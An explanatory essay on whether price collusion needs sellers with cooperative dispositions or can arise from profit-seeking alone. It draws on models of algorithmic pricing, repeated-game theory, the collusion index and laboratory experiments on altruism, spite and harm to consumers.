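# Whether collusion requires cooperative dispositions or emerges from profit maximization alone

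## What counts as collusion, and what counts as a cooperative disposition?

Sellers collude when they hold prices above the competitive level. Members of a cartel do this by meeting, agreeing on a price and promising to keep to it. Sellers can also keep prices high without communicating or agreeing, which economists call tacit collusion. Tacit collusion has become a practical concern since firms began using software to set prices, because programs that learn by trial and error may learn to charge high prices without being programmed to.

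It is hard to tell from a high price why the seller chose it. One seller may decline to undercut a rival because it gives some weight to the rival's profit. Another may care only about its own profit but still decline, because it expects the rival to respond with price cuts of its own. Both charge the same price. Whether collusion requires sellers to have some care for each other or can arise from the pursuit of profit alone depends partly on facts about markets and partly on what "collusion" and "care" mean.

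### A market with two sellers

Much of the research on pricing programs uses one small model market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, chose it to test whether learning programs would collude, and later researchers have kept both the equations and the numbers. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. Each product has a quality of 2 and costs 1 to make. In every round the sellers post their prices at the same moment, and each buyer takes one product, the other, or neither. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the share of buyers who choose seller 1 is

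q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

Economists call this logit demand. The 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 measures differentiation, or how strongly buyers' tastes divide them between the two products. If it were close to zero, nearly everyone would buy the cheaper one.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive price, or Nash price, is the price at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price maximizes the sellers' combined profit. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) puts the competitive price at 1.4729, where each seller earns 0.2229 per round, and the monopoly price at 1.9250, where each earns 0.3375. Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises profit by 51 percent and reduces the share of buyers who buy something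 from about 94 percent to about 73 percent. Any price above the competitive one is supracompetitive, however it came about.

If the sellers can choose only between these two prices, they face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. A seller that charges 1.47 while its rival charges 1.92 earns 0.3679, and the rival earns 0.1180. Compared with both charging 1.92, undercutting raises the seller's profit by 0.0304 and lowers the rival's by 0.2195. A seller that gives its rival's profit at least 14 percent of the weight it gives its own will therefore not undercut a high price, even if the two never meet again. A seller that cares only about its own profit will undercut in a single round. In a longer relationship, it will hold back only if it expects to lose more from the rival's later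 prices than it gains from the cut.

### The collusion index

To compare results across studies, researchers place the sellers' average profit on a scale that runs from the competitive outcome to the monopoly outcome. The collusion index is

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose both sellers charge 1.70, about halfway between the benchmarks. Each then sells 0.4346 units at a margin of 0.70 and earns 0.3042. The index is (0.3042 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229), or 0.71. Raising the price about halfway to the monopoly level yields 71 percent of the extra profit because profit hardly changes near the monopoly price. The programs that Calvano and colleagues trained averaged about 0.85 on this index in their main example.

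Because the index measures profit, it can be zero even when prices are well above the competitive level. If both sellers charged 2.35, 60 percent more than the competitive price, they would lose so many buyers that each would earn 0.2229, the same as under competition. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of language models in a four-seller version of the market, notes that the index turns negative when prices rise even further, as it does when they fall below the competitive level. The same index value can also represent different increases in profit, depending on the number of sellers. An index of 0.5 means profits 26 percent above the competitive level with two sellers, but 73 percent above it with four, where competitive profit is 0.0815 each and monopoly profit is 0.2011.

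### Collusion as an outcome and collusion as conduct

Under the simplest definition, which depends only on prices, sellers collude if prices stay above the competitive level. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, apply this kind of definition to software. They define algorithmic collusion as any persistent supracompetitive outcome that learning programs produce without a human having designed them to. They quote Abada and co-authors, who reason that "harm to consumers comes from supra-competitive prices" and not from the rule or the learning process behind those prices.

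Most economists who study cartels don't count high prices alone as collusion. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, points out that if firms persuaded a government to set a price floor above the competitive level, prices would be high without any collusion. Harrington instead says that firms collude when they use strategies that reward a rival for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. In the simplest such strategy, a firm charges the high price until any firm charges less, then charges the competitive price forever. This is collusion because what a firm charges today affects what its rivals will charge tomorrow.

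A high index does not establish that link. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that a program whose rival picks prices at random does best to charge about 1.58 in every round, whatever happened in the round before. If two programs both did this, neither would be rewarding or punishing the other, yet their index would be 0.38. Calvano and colleagues accept the point and side with Harrington. They add the practical argument that firms would soon discard programs that kept prices high only because they optimized very badly, so such programs would be of little concern to a competition authority.

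Testing for conduct requires an intervention. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Banerjee (2023) trained two programs in the market described above until they settled at an average price of 1.65, then forced one seller's price down by about 0.16 for five rounds. The other seller lowered its price by about 0.06. When Banerjee instead forced the price up by the same amount, the other seller raised its price by about 0.10. The second seller's cut may not have been punishment, even though it appeared to punish cuts and tolerate rises. *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) notes that lowering one's price after a rival's cut is often just the competitive response, and that only punishment that costs the punisher something in the short run is strong evidence of an attempt to collude. In this market, a seller that considered only the current round would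 also respond to a cut of that size by lowering its price, by about 0.07. Another of Banerjee's results is stronger evidence of punishment. Starting from high prices, he forced one seller to undercut and then let both programs run freely. The undercutter lost more in later rounds than it had gained immediately.

The choice between the two definitions can change the answer to the main question. Two sellers might each keep their price at 1.92 because they care about the other's profit, and go on doing so even if the other cut its price. Under the outcome definition, this is collusion produced by a cooperative disposition alone, but under the conduct definition it is not collusion, because neither seller punishes anything. Two profit-seeking programs might also charge 1.92 because they have learned badly. This would show that collusion needs no regard for others, but only if collusion is defined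 by outcome. Calvano and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in an early simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, where programs held back output even more when they had no memory, which they would need to punish a rival, and no concern for the future, which would give them a reason to fear punishment.

Harrington's account also leans towards the view that collusion can emerge from profit maximization alone. He describes collusion as a self-enforcing contract, which each firm keeps out of narrow self-interest. If that is what collusion is, it cannot require firms to have any regard for each other. It is still an open question whether selfish sellers reach such a contract in practice, and whether sellers with some regard for each other reach it more easily.

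Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, forbids agreements to limit competition, and courts usually look for evidence that the firms communicated. Tacit collusion is therefore generally lawful. Dorner quotes Judge Stephen Breyer's practical reason for this, which is that a court can hardly order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its competitors will react.

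### Measuring a cooperative disposition

A cooperative disposition, or prosociality, is a lasting tendency to give weight to other parties' payoffs. Researchers try to measure it in settings where generosity brings no return. In the dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. The second player can neither repay a gift nor punish a refusal, so the giver simply loses whatever they give away.

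The prisoner's dilemma is a less clean measure of a cooperative disposition, since a player's choice may depend on a guess about what the other will do. It is still useful if the players meet only once. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, analysed the choices of 178 psychology students in eight versions of the game. The students believed that they faced a different partner each time, and they learned nothing about anyone's choices until the end, so they had no reason to build a reputation or retaliate. On average they cooperated in about five of the eight games.

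The students' cooperation depended on the payoffs. Haesevoets and colleagues varied the conflict between the players using an index that divides the gain from mutual cooperation by the gap between the payoffs from exploiting and being exploited. About three quarters of the students cooperated at 0.80, and about half did at 0.20. The two-price market above has a value of 0.46. At 0.40, the nearest value in the experiment, 53 percent cooperated when the sums were small and 65 percent when they were twice as large. Many people will therefore pass up a gain roughly like this one at a stranger's expense, even when the stranger can't repay them, at least for small sums.

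Measuring social value orientation requires no move by an opponent. In the version that Haesevoets and colleagues used, a person makes six hypothetical choices about how to divide resources between themselves and someone else. The choices yield an angle, and a larger angle means more concern for the other person. The students' angles ranged from −2 to 52 degrees and averaged 31.

Such scores may be only weakly related to behaviour outside the laboratory. Haesevoets and colleagues cite a review that found an average correlation of only .14 between behaviour in games and behaviour in the field. They found a higher correlation, .28, when they added up the scores from all eight prisoner's dilemmas and compared the total with twelve self-reported behaviours, such as giving blood and volunteering. That still leaves more than nine tenths of the variation unexplained, and none of the twelve behaviours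 involved setting prices.

These games also leave out third parties. When two students cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, everyone in the game gains, but when two sellers cooperate, their customers pay higher prices. This is why Dorner can describe collusion as a form of antisocial cooperation. A high score in these games does not show whether a player who became a seller would side with a rival or with the buyers.

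When the same two players meet repeatedly, a selfish player may cooperate now to secure cooperation later, and its moves will look just like a kind player's. A high rate of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can therefore reflect kindness, calculation or both. Using that rate as a measure of disposition to predict collusion would be close to circular, because tacit collusion is itself cooperation in a repeated game. A useful measure has to come from a setting where a selfish player does better overall by not cooperating.

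### What "necessary" and "sufficient" would mean

A cooperative disposition is necessary for collusion if sellers without it never collude. One sound case of collusion among sellers who care only about profit would refute this. The disposition is sufficient if sellers who have it always collude, which a group of prosocial sellers charging the competitive price would disprove. The table lists the four combinations of disposition and collusion, with the evidence that would demonstrate each.

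| | Sellers collude | Sellers do not collude |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative disposition present** | Sellers who score high in one-shot games keep prices high. This fits the view that disposition matters but cannot show that it is needed. | Sellers who score high charge about 1.47, perhaps out of regard for buyers. This refutes sufficiency. |
| **Cooperative disposition absent** | Sellers with no aim but profit keep prices high. This refutes necessity. The main candidates are the programs of Calvano and colleagues. | Sellers with no aim but profit charge about 1.47. This shows that the profit motive does not lead to collusion by itself. Most of the programs of Bichler and colleagues belong here. |

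The bottom row is easier to fill with confidence. The programs in both studies pursue only their own profit, so they have no disposition to measure, yet they fall in different columns. Bichler and colleagues tested several simple learning methods that are popular for pricing and found that most of them settle at or next to the competitive price. High prices persisted only in special cases, chiefly when every seller ran the same version of certain methods. Even the programs of Calvano and colleagues came close to competitive pricing once the researchers removed their memory of past prices. When the researchers instead gave future profit much less weight, the index fell from above 0.80 to 0.16, little more than the 0.12 that the coarse list of permitted prices could produce on its own. If profit-seeking does lead to collusion, it also requires conditions such as memory of past prices and enough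 weight on future profit.

A cooperative disposition could also matter without being necessary or sufficient for collusion, just as smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer. Sellers with some regard for their rivals might collude more often, at higher prices, or in markets where purely selfish sellers would undercut each other. Testing this requires comparing sellers who differ in disposition but face the same market, rather than examining single cases, and measuring their disposition beforehand in a different game.

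## Why would a selfish seller keep its price high?

In a single round, a selfish seller gains even more from undercutting if it can charge any price. Against a rival that charges the monopoly price of 1.925, its best choice is about 1.66. It then sells to 62 percent of buyers instead of 36 percent and earns 0.4117 instead of 0.3375, while the rival's profit drops to 0.2007. The rival can reason the same way. Its best reply to 1.66 is about 1.55, the best reply to 1.55 is about 1.51, and the steps shrink until both charge 1.47. Both would earn more at 1.925, but in a single round neither can keep its price high only on the condition that the other does too.

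### Grim trigger

Sellers that meet round after round can respond to each other's past prices. The simplest way to do so is grim trigger, the strategy Harrington used to illustrate collusion, in which any price cut brings back the competitive price forever. The classic analysis is Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). Fudenberg and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986) restates the result that players who value the future enough can sustain any outcome they all prefer to the one-round equilibrium by threatening to return to that equilibrium for good.

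How much they must value the future depends on three profits. Let C be what each seller earns per round while both charge the high price, D what a seller earns in the round in which it undercuts, and N the competitive profit. The discount factor δ is the value of next round's profit relative to this round's. If the rival plays grim trigger, a seller that always keeps its price high can expect

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

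A seller that undercuts now will face competitive prices from the next round on, and can expect

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN / (1 − δ)

Keeping the price high is at least as profitable if C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

The numerator is the one-round gain from undercutting. The denominator is that gain plus the profit the undercutter loses in each later round. In the two-seller market the threshold is (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229), or 0.39, which matches the roughly 40 percent that Calvano and colleagues give. The calculation assumes that a seller does not care about its rival. If it did, the threshold would change because the seller's gain from undercutting would change.

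This requires little patience. If firms discount the future only because money earns interest, a discount factor of 0.39 corresponds to an interest rate of about 154 percent per round. A firm that resets its prices every week will be far more patient than that, unless it expects to leave the market soon.

A threat also has to be credible. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) point out that retaliation must be in the punisher's own interest once the price cut has happened. Grim trigger is credible because a seller that expects its rival to charge 1.47 forever can do no better than to charge 1.47 itself. A temporary price war that pushes profits below the competitive level would be a stronger deterrent, but it also costs the punisher money, so the punisher needs some later reward.

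Sellers too impatient to sustain the monopoly price may still sustain a lower one. In the two-seller market, a price of 1.80 requires a discount factor of only 0.26 and gives a collusion index of 0.90. A price of 1.70 requires a discount factor of 0.17 and gives an index of 0.71. Close to the competitive price, sellers gain almost nothing by undercutting, so even very impatient sellers could keep prices slightly above it.

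Adding sellers makes collusion harder because each seller gets a smaller share of the collusive profit and can take customers from more rivals by undercutting them. With four sellers, the monopoly price is 2.05. A seller that cuts its price to about 1.61 raises its profit from 0.2011 to 0.3552, and the threshold becomes 0.1541 / 0.2737, or 0.56. The last column of the table gives the thresholds that Ivaldi and colleagues derive for identical products.

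| Sellers | Collusive profit (C) | Undercutting profit (D) | Competitive profit (N) | Lowest δ for the monopoly price | Lowest δ if products are identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3375 | 0.4117 | 0.2229 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.2500 | 0.3744 | 0.1202 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.2011 | 0.3552 | 0.0815 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

With identical products, the slightest price cut captures the whole market and competition drives profit to zero, so the threshold for n sellers is 1 − 1/n. The threshold is lower in the running example because some buyers stay with the product they prefer, which limits how much a seller can gain by undercutting.

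The argument also requires that the sellers not know which round is the last. If they do, both will undercut in it, since no punishment can follow. They then have nothing to lose by undercutting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin describe an exception that other theorists had found. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other isn't simply maximizing its payoff, cooperation can survive for most of a long but finite game, because even a selfish player gains by appearing to be that kind of player. Sellers who care only about profit could therefore keep prices high if they suspect each other of having a cooperative disposition.

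### What sellers can observe

Grim trigger works only if sellers notice price cuts. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that all sellers in concentrated markets wish to collude, and tried to explain why only some succeed. He argued that colluding sellers must be able to detect secret discounts. If a rival has a 1 percent chance of hearing about any one discount, a seller that gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63 percent chance of being found out, and one that gives them to 1,000 is almost certain to be. Stigler therefore expected collusion to hold better against many small buyers than against a few large ones. He also expected it to work well against governments that open sealed bids in public, since every bidder then learns what the others offered.

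Sellers must be more patient to sustain collusion when price cuts take longer to detect. If a price cut goes unnoticed for k rounds, the undercutter earns D in each, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N). With two sellers, a delay of two rounds raises the threshold for δ from 0.39 to 0.63, and a delay of ten rounds raises it to 0.91.

Sellers may also be unable to tell a rival's cheating from weak demand. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which falls in either case. The firms restrict output until the price drops below a trigger level, compete for a fixed number of rounds, and then restrict output again. In equilibrium no firm ever cheats by overproducing, and every firm knows this, yet price wars still break out whenever demand is low enough. The firms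 have to fight them because each would have a reason to overproduce if low prices had no consequences. Repeated price wars may therefore be part of how collusion works in a market, though outsiders might think they show it failing.

In both accounts, sellers' motive stays the same, and whether collusion lasts depends on what they know. Pricing software may make this information easier to get. Calvano and colleagues give each program its rival's exact price from the previous round. They defend this by noting that Amazon lets sellers look up any product's current and past prices with a simple query.

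### From possible to actual

Grim trigger is one of many equilibria. Under the folk theorem, which Fudenberg and Maskin proved for players who discount the future, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra technical condition. In the two-seller market, a rival that sells at cost can hold a seller's profit down to about 0.07 per round. Two patient sellers could therefore settle on almost any average profit between 0.07 and 0.3375 each, including profits well below the competitive 0.2229. Charging 1.47 in every round, whatever has happened before, is also an equilibrium at every level of patience. A seller whose rival does this would lose profit by charging more.

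The theorem thus shows that selfish sellers can collude, but gives no reason to expect that they will. For example, the index for Calvano and colleagues' programs fell to 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35, although grim trigger could still have held the price at 1.80, for an index of 0.90.

Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, divide collusion into two problems, starting it and keeping it going, and observe that folk theorems deal only with the second. Green and Porter had acknowledged this limit in their own model. Because the scheme was so complicated, they thought it more natural to suppose that firms had explicitly agreed on it than that they had arrived at it spontaneously.

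Starting to charge a high price is risky even for sellers patient enough to sustain it. If a seller raises its price from 1.47 to 1.92 and its rival doesn't follow, its profit for that round falls from 0.2229 to 0.1180. Suppose that the sellers can charge only these two prices, and that each either plays grim trigger or charges 1.47 forever. Grim trigger is then an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.21. But at δ = 0.30, a seller should try the high price only if it is at least 85 percent sure that its rival is also playing grim trigger. The required probability falls to 50 percent at δ = 0.54 and to 5 percent at δ = 0.95, the value that Calvano and colleagues used in their main example.

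Experiments with people suggest that this kind of confidence matters. Experimenters imitate discounting by ending a repeated game at random, so that a 90 percent chance of another round represents a discount factor of 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled more than 157,000 choices by 2,415 people in prisoner's dilemmas. For one set of payoffs, they estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to about 90 percent increases cooperation in the opening round from 49 to 62 percent the first time people play. By their fifteenth repeated game, the same change increases it from 20 to 81 percent. Yet many people defect even where cooperation is an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where cooperating remained worthwhile despite considerable doubt about whether the other player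 would cooperate.

*Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality* (Bland, Bochet and colleagues, 2023) compares people's behavior in repeated games with what a model of selfish players predicts. In one game, selfish players can sustain cooperation at a discount factor of 0.57, and at 0.70 cooperating becomes the better choice for someone who gives the other player an even chance of cooperating. At 0.8, above both thresholds, only 34 percent of opening moves were cooperative. In a game with a larger reward for mutual cooperation, where the thresholds are 0.14 and 0.40, 70 percent were. The selfish model predicted these differences between games well, but it predicted the level of cooperation less accurately. When the experimenters set the discount factor at 0.1 in the more rewarding game, too low for selfish players to sustain cooperation, 40 percent of opening moves were still cooperative.

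Talking can give players the confidence they need to reach a cooperative equilibrium, but only where the incentives already support one comfortably. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the game in which fewer than 1 percent of players cooperated at the start. When players could exchange messages beforehand, 95 percent cooperated at the start and cooperation over the rest of the game averaged 80 percent, even though the payoffs were the same. The messages had no effect when the researchers lowered the discount factor until cooperation was only barely an equilibrium.

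Sellers that don't talk need another way to reach an understanding. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) models firms that all know their rivals will match price increases, but don't know who will go first or how high the price should go. A firm that leads loses sales until the others catch up, so it raises its price only as long as the later gain outweighs that loss. Prices rise above the competitive level but stay below the highest price the firms could have sustained by agreeing openly.

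A cooperative disposition could also help sellers start charging high prices. A seller that cares somewhat about its rival may be more willing to risk raising its price first, and a reputation for caring may persuade others to follow. Learning programs don't need a theory of their rivals' intentions, but the prices they happen to try early on could affect which equilibrium they reach.

Shared design might matter most when there are several sellers. Suppose a seller has three rivals, and a high price is worth trying only if there is at least a 50 percent chance that all three will cooperate. If the rivals decide independently, the seller needs to be 79 percent sure of each one, but if they are certain to act alike, 50 percent is enough, as with a single rival. Boczoń and colleagues found that people's behaviour over the course of a game fitted the independent case, with larger groups cooperating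 less. Sellers that know they all run the same pricing program would have better reason to expect one another to act alike.

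## Does caring about others raise prices or lower them?

A seller that cares about others may care about its rival, its customers or both. A price cut helps customers but hurts the rival, so such a seller might charge more or less than a selfish one, depending on how much it cares about each.

### Regard for rivals and regard for buyers

The effects are easiest to work out in a market where sellers choose how much to produce, as in Green and Porter's model. Two sellers make the same product at a cost of c per unit and simultaneously choose their outputs, q₁ and q₂. The price is a − Q, where Q is total output and a is the lowest price at which nobody would buy. Seller 1's profit is π₁ = (a − Q − c)q₁. Consumer surplus, which is what buyers are willing to pay minus what they do pay, is Q²/2.

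Suppose that seller 1 maximizes

π₁ + λπ₂ + γQ²/2

Here λ is how much a seller cares about its rival, and γ is how much it cares about buyers. If λ is 0.5, the seller values a dollar of its rival's profit as much as 50 cents of its own. A negative λ means spite.

If seller 1 produces one more unit, it earns the margin on that unit, a − Q − c. The extra unit also lowers the price of every unit by 1, which costs seller 1 an amount q₁, costs its rival q₂ and saves buyers Q. Seller 1 expands until the weighted gains and losses cancel out:

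a − c − Q − q₁ − λq₂ + γQ = 0

If both sellers have the same weights, they produce the same quantity q, so that Q = 2q. Substituting this gives

q = (a − c) / (3 + λ − 2γ)

The table shows what follows in a single round if a is 13 and c is 1.

| Sellers | λ | γ | Output of each | Price | Profit of each | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 32 |
| Care fully about each other only | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 18 | 18 |
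| Care half as much about everyone else as about themselves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 3.40 | 11.52 | 46.08 |
| Care about everyone equally | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 72 |
| Spiteful towards each other | −1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 72 |

Selfish sellers charge 5, which is the competitive (Nash) price in this market, although it is well above cost. Sellers who care fully about each other, and not at all about buyers, charge the monopoly price of 7. They do so even when they meet only once and make no threats. Their pricing is collusive if collusion is defined by outcome, but not if it is defined by conduct.

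Sellers who care about everyone equally charge what the product costs to make, and so do sellers who value a rival's loss as much as their own gain. More generally, if λ is the weight each seller puts on the other's profit and γ the weight on consumer surplus, a pair with λ = γ = x produces the same output as a pair with λ = −x and γ = 0. An observer therefore can't tell from a low price alone whether the sellers are impartially kind or spiteful.

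With two sellers, the price falls below the selfish level when γ, the weight on buyers, is more than half of λ, the weight on the rival. The threshold is half because an extra unit of output saves buyers 2q and costs the rival q. With n sellers, γ must exceed λ(n − 1)/n, which is three quarters of λ when there are four. Because (n − 1)/n is always below 1, sellers in this market who give rivals and buyers the same weight always charge less than selfish sellers do.

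Impartial kindness has a weaker effect in the price-setting market of Calvano and colleagues. A seller there that cuts its price helps only its own customers, and its rival loses about 89 cents for every dollar those customers save. Sellers therefore have to care about buyers about nine tenths as much as they care about rivals before the price falls below 1.47, the price selfish sellers set. If the weights on rivals (λ) and buyers (γ) are both 0.5, the price is 1.44. Favouring the rival over buyers changes the price far more. If λ is 0.5 and γ is zero, the price is 1.71 and the collusion index is 0.73.

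### Where the weight on a rival comes from

The economist Francis Edgeworth introduced a weight like λ in 1881. He imagined two people bargaining over a contract, each maximizing their own utility plus a fraction of the other's, and called the fraction a coefficient of "effective sympathy". He noted that as sympathy grows, the range of contracts they might settle on narrows towards the one that maximizes their combined utility. If the two are sellers with no regard for the buyers, who have no part in the bargain, that contract sets the monopoly price.

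*A Note on the Equivalence of the Conjectural Variations Solution* (Escrihuela-Villar, 2015) traces the weight's use in oligopoly theory to Cyert and DeGroot, who called it a "coefficient of cooperation" in 1973. The note proves that this weight leads to the same output as an older assumption that involves no sympathy. If a selfish seller believes that its rival will produce λ more units for each extra unit the seller produces, it chooses the same output as a seller with regard λ. If it expects the rival to match every change in full, it produces the monopoly quantity.

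Critics of the older assumption object that a rival can't react within a single round, so the belief that it will is false. But the equivalence still means that an economist who estimates λ from market data may have measured either fellow feeling or only an expectation that rivals will follow.

A selfish firm can also have a positive λ for financial reasons. If each of two firms holds a third of the other's shares without controlling it, each firm's owners receive two thirds of their own firm's profit and one third of the rival's, so they should run their firm as though λ were 0.5. In a laboratory market, Benndorf and Odenkirchen (2021) gave sellers shares in each other. The products were identical, so a seller could win all the buyers by charging slightly less. When the same sellers met repeatedly, they colluded more if they held shares in each other than if they didn't.

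In one-shot meetings, average prices rose with the size of the shareholding. Standard theory doesn't predict this, since a seller that holds less than half of its rival still gains by undercutting any price above cost. Benndorf and Odenkirchen explain the result with a model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. A seller that owns shares in its rival loses less by failing to undercut it, so it makes that mistake more often. Shareholdings can thus lead sellers to behave as if they cared about each other, without changing their dispositions.

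### When the sellers meet repeatedly

Regard for a rival raises the price in a single round but helps a cartel surprisingly little if the sellers are patient. The grim trigger condition from the previous section, δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N), shows why when γ is zero and each of the three payoffs includes λ times the rival's profit.

Write m for a − c. If each seller produces its half of the monopoly output, m/4, each values the result at

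C = (1 + λ)m²/8

A seller that cheats while its rival produces m/4 does best to produce (3 − λ)m/8, which it values at

D = (3 + λ)²m²/64

After that, both produce the one-round output m/(3 + λ), which each values at

N = (1 + λ)²m²/(3 + λ)²

The gain from cheating, D − C, simplifies to (1 − λ)²m²/64. Dividing it by D − N gives the lowest discount factor at which the sellers can sustain the monopoly output:

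δ = (3 + λ)² / (λ² + 14λ + 17)

The next table uses the same market as before, with m = 12. It shows gains and losses in the seller's own valuation, which includes its regard for its rival.

| λ | One-round price | Gain from cheating once | Loss in each later round | Lowest δ for monopoly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 3.40 | 5.06 | 3.24 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 0.53 |
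| 0.5 | 6.14 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 6.85 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Selfish sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.53 to sustain collusion. As λ approaches 1, that minimum falls only to 0.50, because caring about a rival removes most of the punishment for cheating along with most of the temptation. At exactly 1, the sellers need no patience, because they would choose the monopoly output anyway. A selfish seller who cheats faces a price of 5 from the next round on. If both sellers have λ = 0.5, that price is 6.14, which isn't much worse than the monopoly price of 7.

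Economists noticed this side effect of kindness in families before applying it to markets. In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue that altruists struggle to enforce agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish a betrayal. Others may see an altruist as a "softy" and ignore their threats to punish.

Povey (2020), in *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, identifies three effects of altruism. More altruistic people are less tempted to harm others, less willing to punish, and less hurt by a punishment that benefits someone else. In Povey's game, players take turns deciding whether to gain something at a larger cost to another player, and anyone who does so can expect the same treatment later. Povey finds that full cooperation generally requires a middling level of altruism, because too little leaves the temptation too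 strong and too much makes the threats too weak. In the quantity-setting market, the reduced temptation always outweighs the weaker punishment, but only slightly.

At a λ of 0.5, regard for a rival helps a cartel more in the price-setting market than in the quantity-setting market. It lowers the discount factor required for collusion in the price-setting market from 0.39 to 0.30. Raising λ from there towards 1 increases the requirement to 0.33, because the punishment for cheating then weakens faster than the temptation to cheat.

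These thresholds matter only to sellers whose patience is close to them. Selfish sellers who are more patient than that can already sustain the monopoly price, so regard for each other would not let them sustain a higher one. Regard matters more when threats fail, for instance if sellers meet only once or can hide their price cuts. In those cases, sellers with λ = 0.5 still charge 6.14, while selfish sellers charge 5.

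Spite has a much larger effect. A seller with λ = −1 cares only about the gap between its own profit and its rival's. That gap is zero whether both charge the monopoly price or both sell at cost, so a price war does not punish cheating. Cheating does put the seller ahead, so two such sellers cannot sustain the monopoly price, or any other price above cost, however patient they are. With milder spite, at λ = −0.5, the required discount factor is 0.61 in the quantity-setting market and 0.63 in the price-setting one.

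A firm can have a negative λ without a malicious owner if it judges its managers by their performance relative to competitors. Escrihuela-Villar mentions this practice as one reason for studying negative weights. Matsumura and Matsushima (2012), in *Competitiveness and Stability of Collusive Behavior*, add relative performance to firms' objectives and show that the more it counts, the less stable collusion becomes.

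Sellers who care only about profit are therefore unlikely to be the least collusive. They can collude if they are patient, while sellers who would give up profit to beat a rival may be unable to. Collusion doesn't require sellers to wish their rivals well, but it does require that they not be too hostile to them.

### Experiments that give collusion a victim

The model treats γ as a fixed number, and experiments can test whether people behave as though their γ were fixed. Several researchers have run versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which a third party loses when the two players cooperate. Players who care about the third party should cooperate less.

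Haucap, Heldman and Rau (2021), in *Gender and collusion*, found that they do. They ran an online experiment with a German university's participant pool and analysed data from 382 people. In each group of three, two sellers chose between a "high price" and a "low price", and the third person, who stood for the consumer, made no choice. The sellers received €14 each if both chose the high price and €10 each if both chose the low one. If they chose differently, the one with the low price received €16 and the other €8. The consumer started with €6. In one version of the game the consumer always kept it, and in the other the consumer lost €3 if both sellers chose the high price.

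When the high price did not harm the consumer, 52 percent of sellers chose it, compared with 38 percent when it did. A seller who expects the other to choose the high price can gain €2 by undercutting, which costs the other seller €6. A weight λ of one third on the other seller's payoff is enough to stop them. If undercutting also saves the consumer €3, a seller who weights the consumer and the other seller equally needs a λ of two thirds to keep the high price.

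Women accounted for most of the drop. The share of women choosing the high price fell from 52 to 32 percent, while the share of men fell from 51 to 45 percent, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Haucap and colleagues link the women's response to a tendency to feel guilt and shame.

*Social Preferences and Collusion* (Cotten, Li and Santore, 2020) reports a similar result from a repeated game. Pairs of sellers chose quantities in a market where the consumer was either a person or a robot. A human consumer earned money unless the sellers colluded on low quantities. Sellers chose collusive quantities less often, and earned less, when the consumer was human, even though repeated play gave them the usual selfish reasons to collude.

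Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Oligopoly as a Socially Embedded Dilemma*, Engel and Zhurakhovska (2011) used a game with neutral labels so that participants' knowledge of cartel law would not influence them. In some versions cooperation harmed a third participant, and in some the gains from cooperating were uncertain. Uncertainty reduced cooperation slightly. Harm to the third participant made no difference overall, but it was associated with more cooperation after accounting for what players expected of each other. According to Haucap and colleagues, however, cooperation fell as the harm grew in a later experiment by the same pair.

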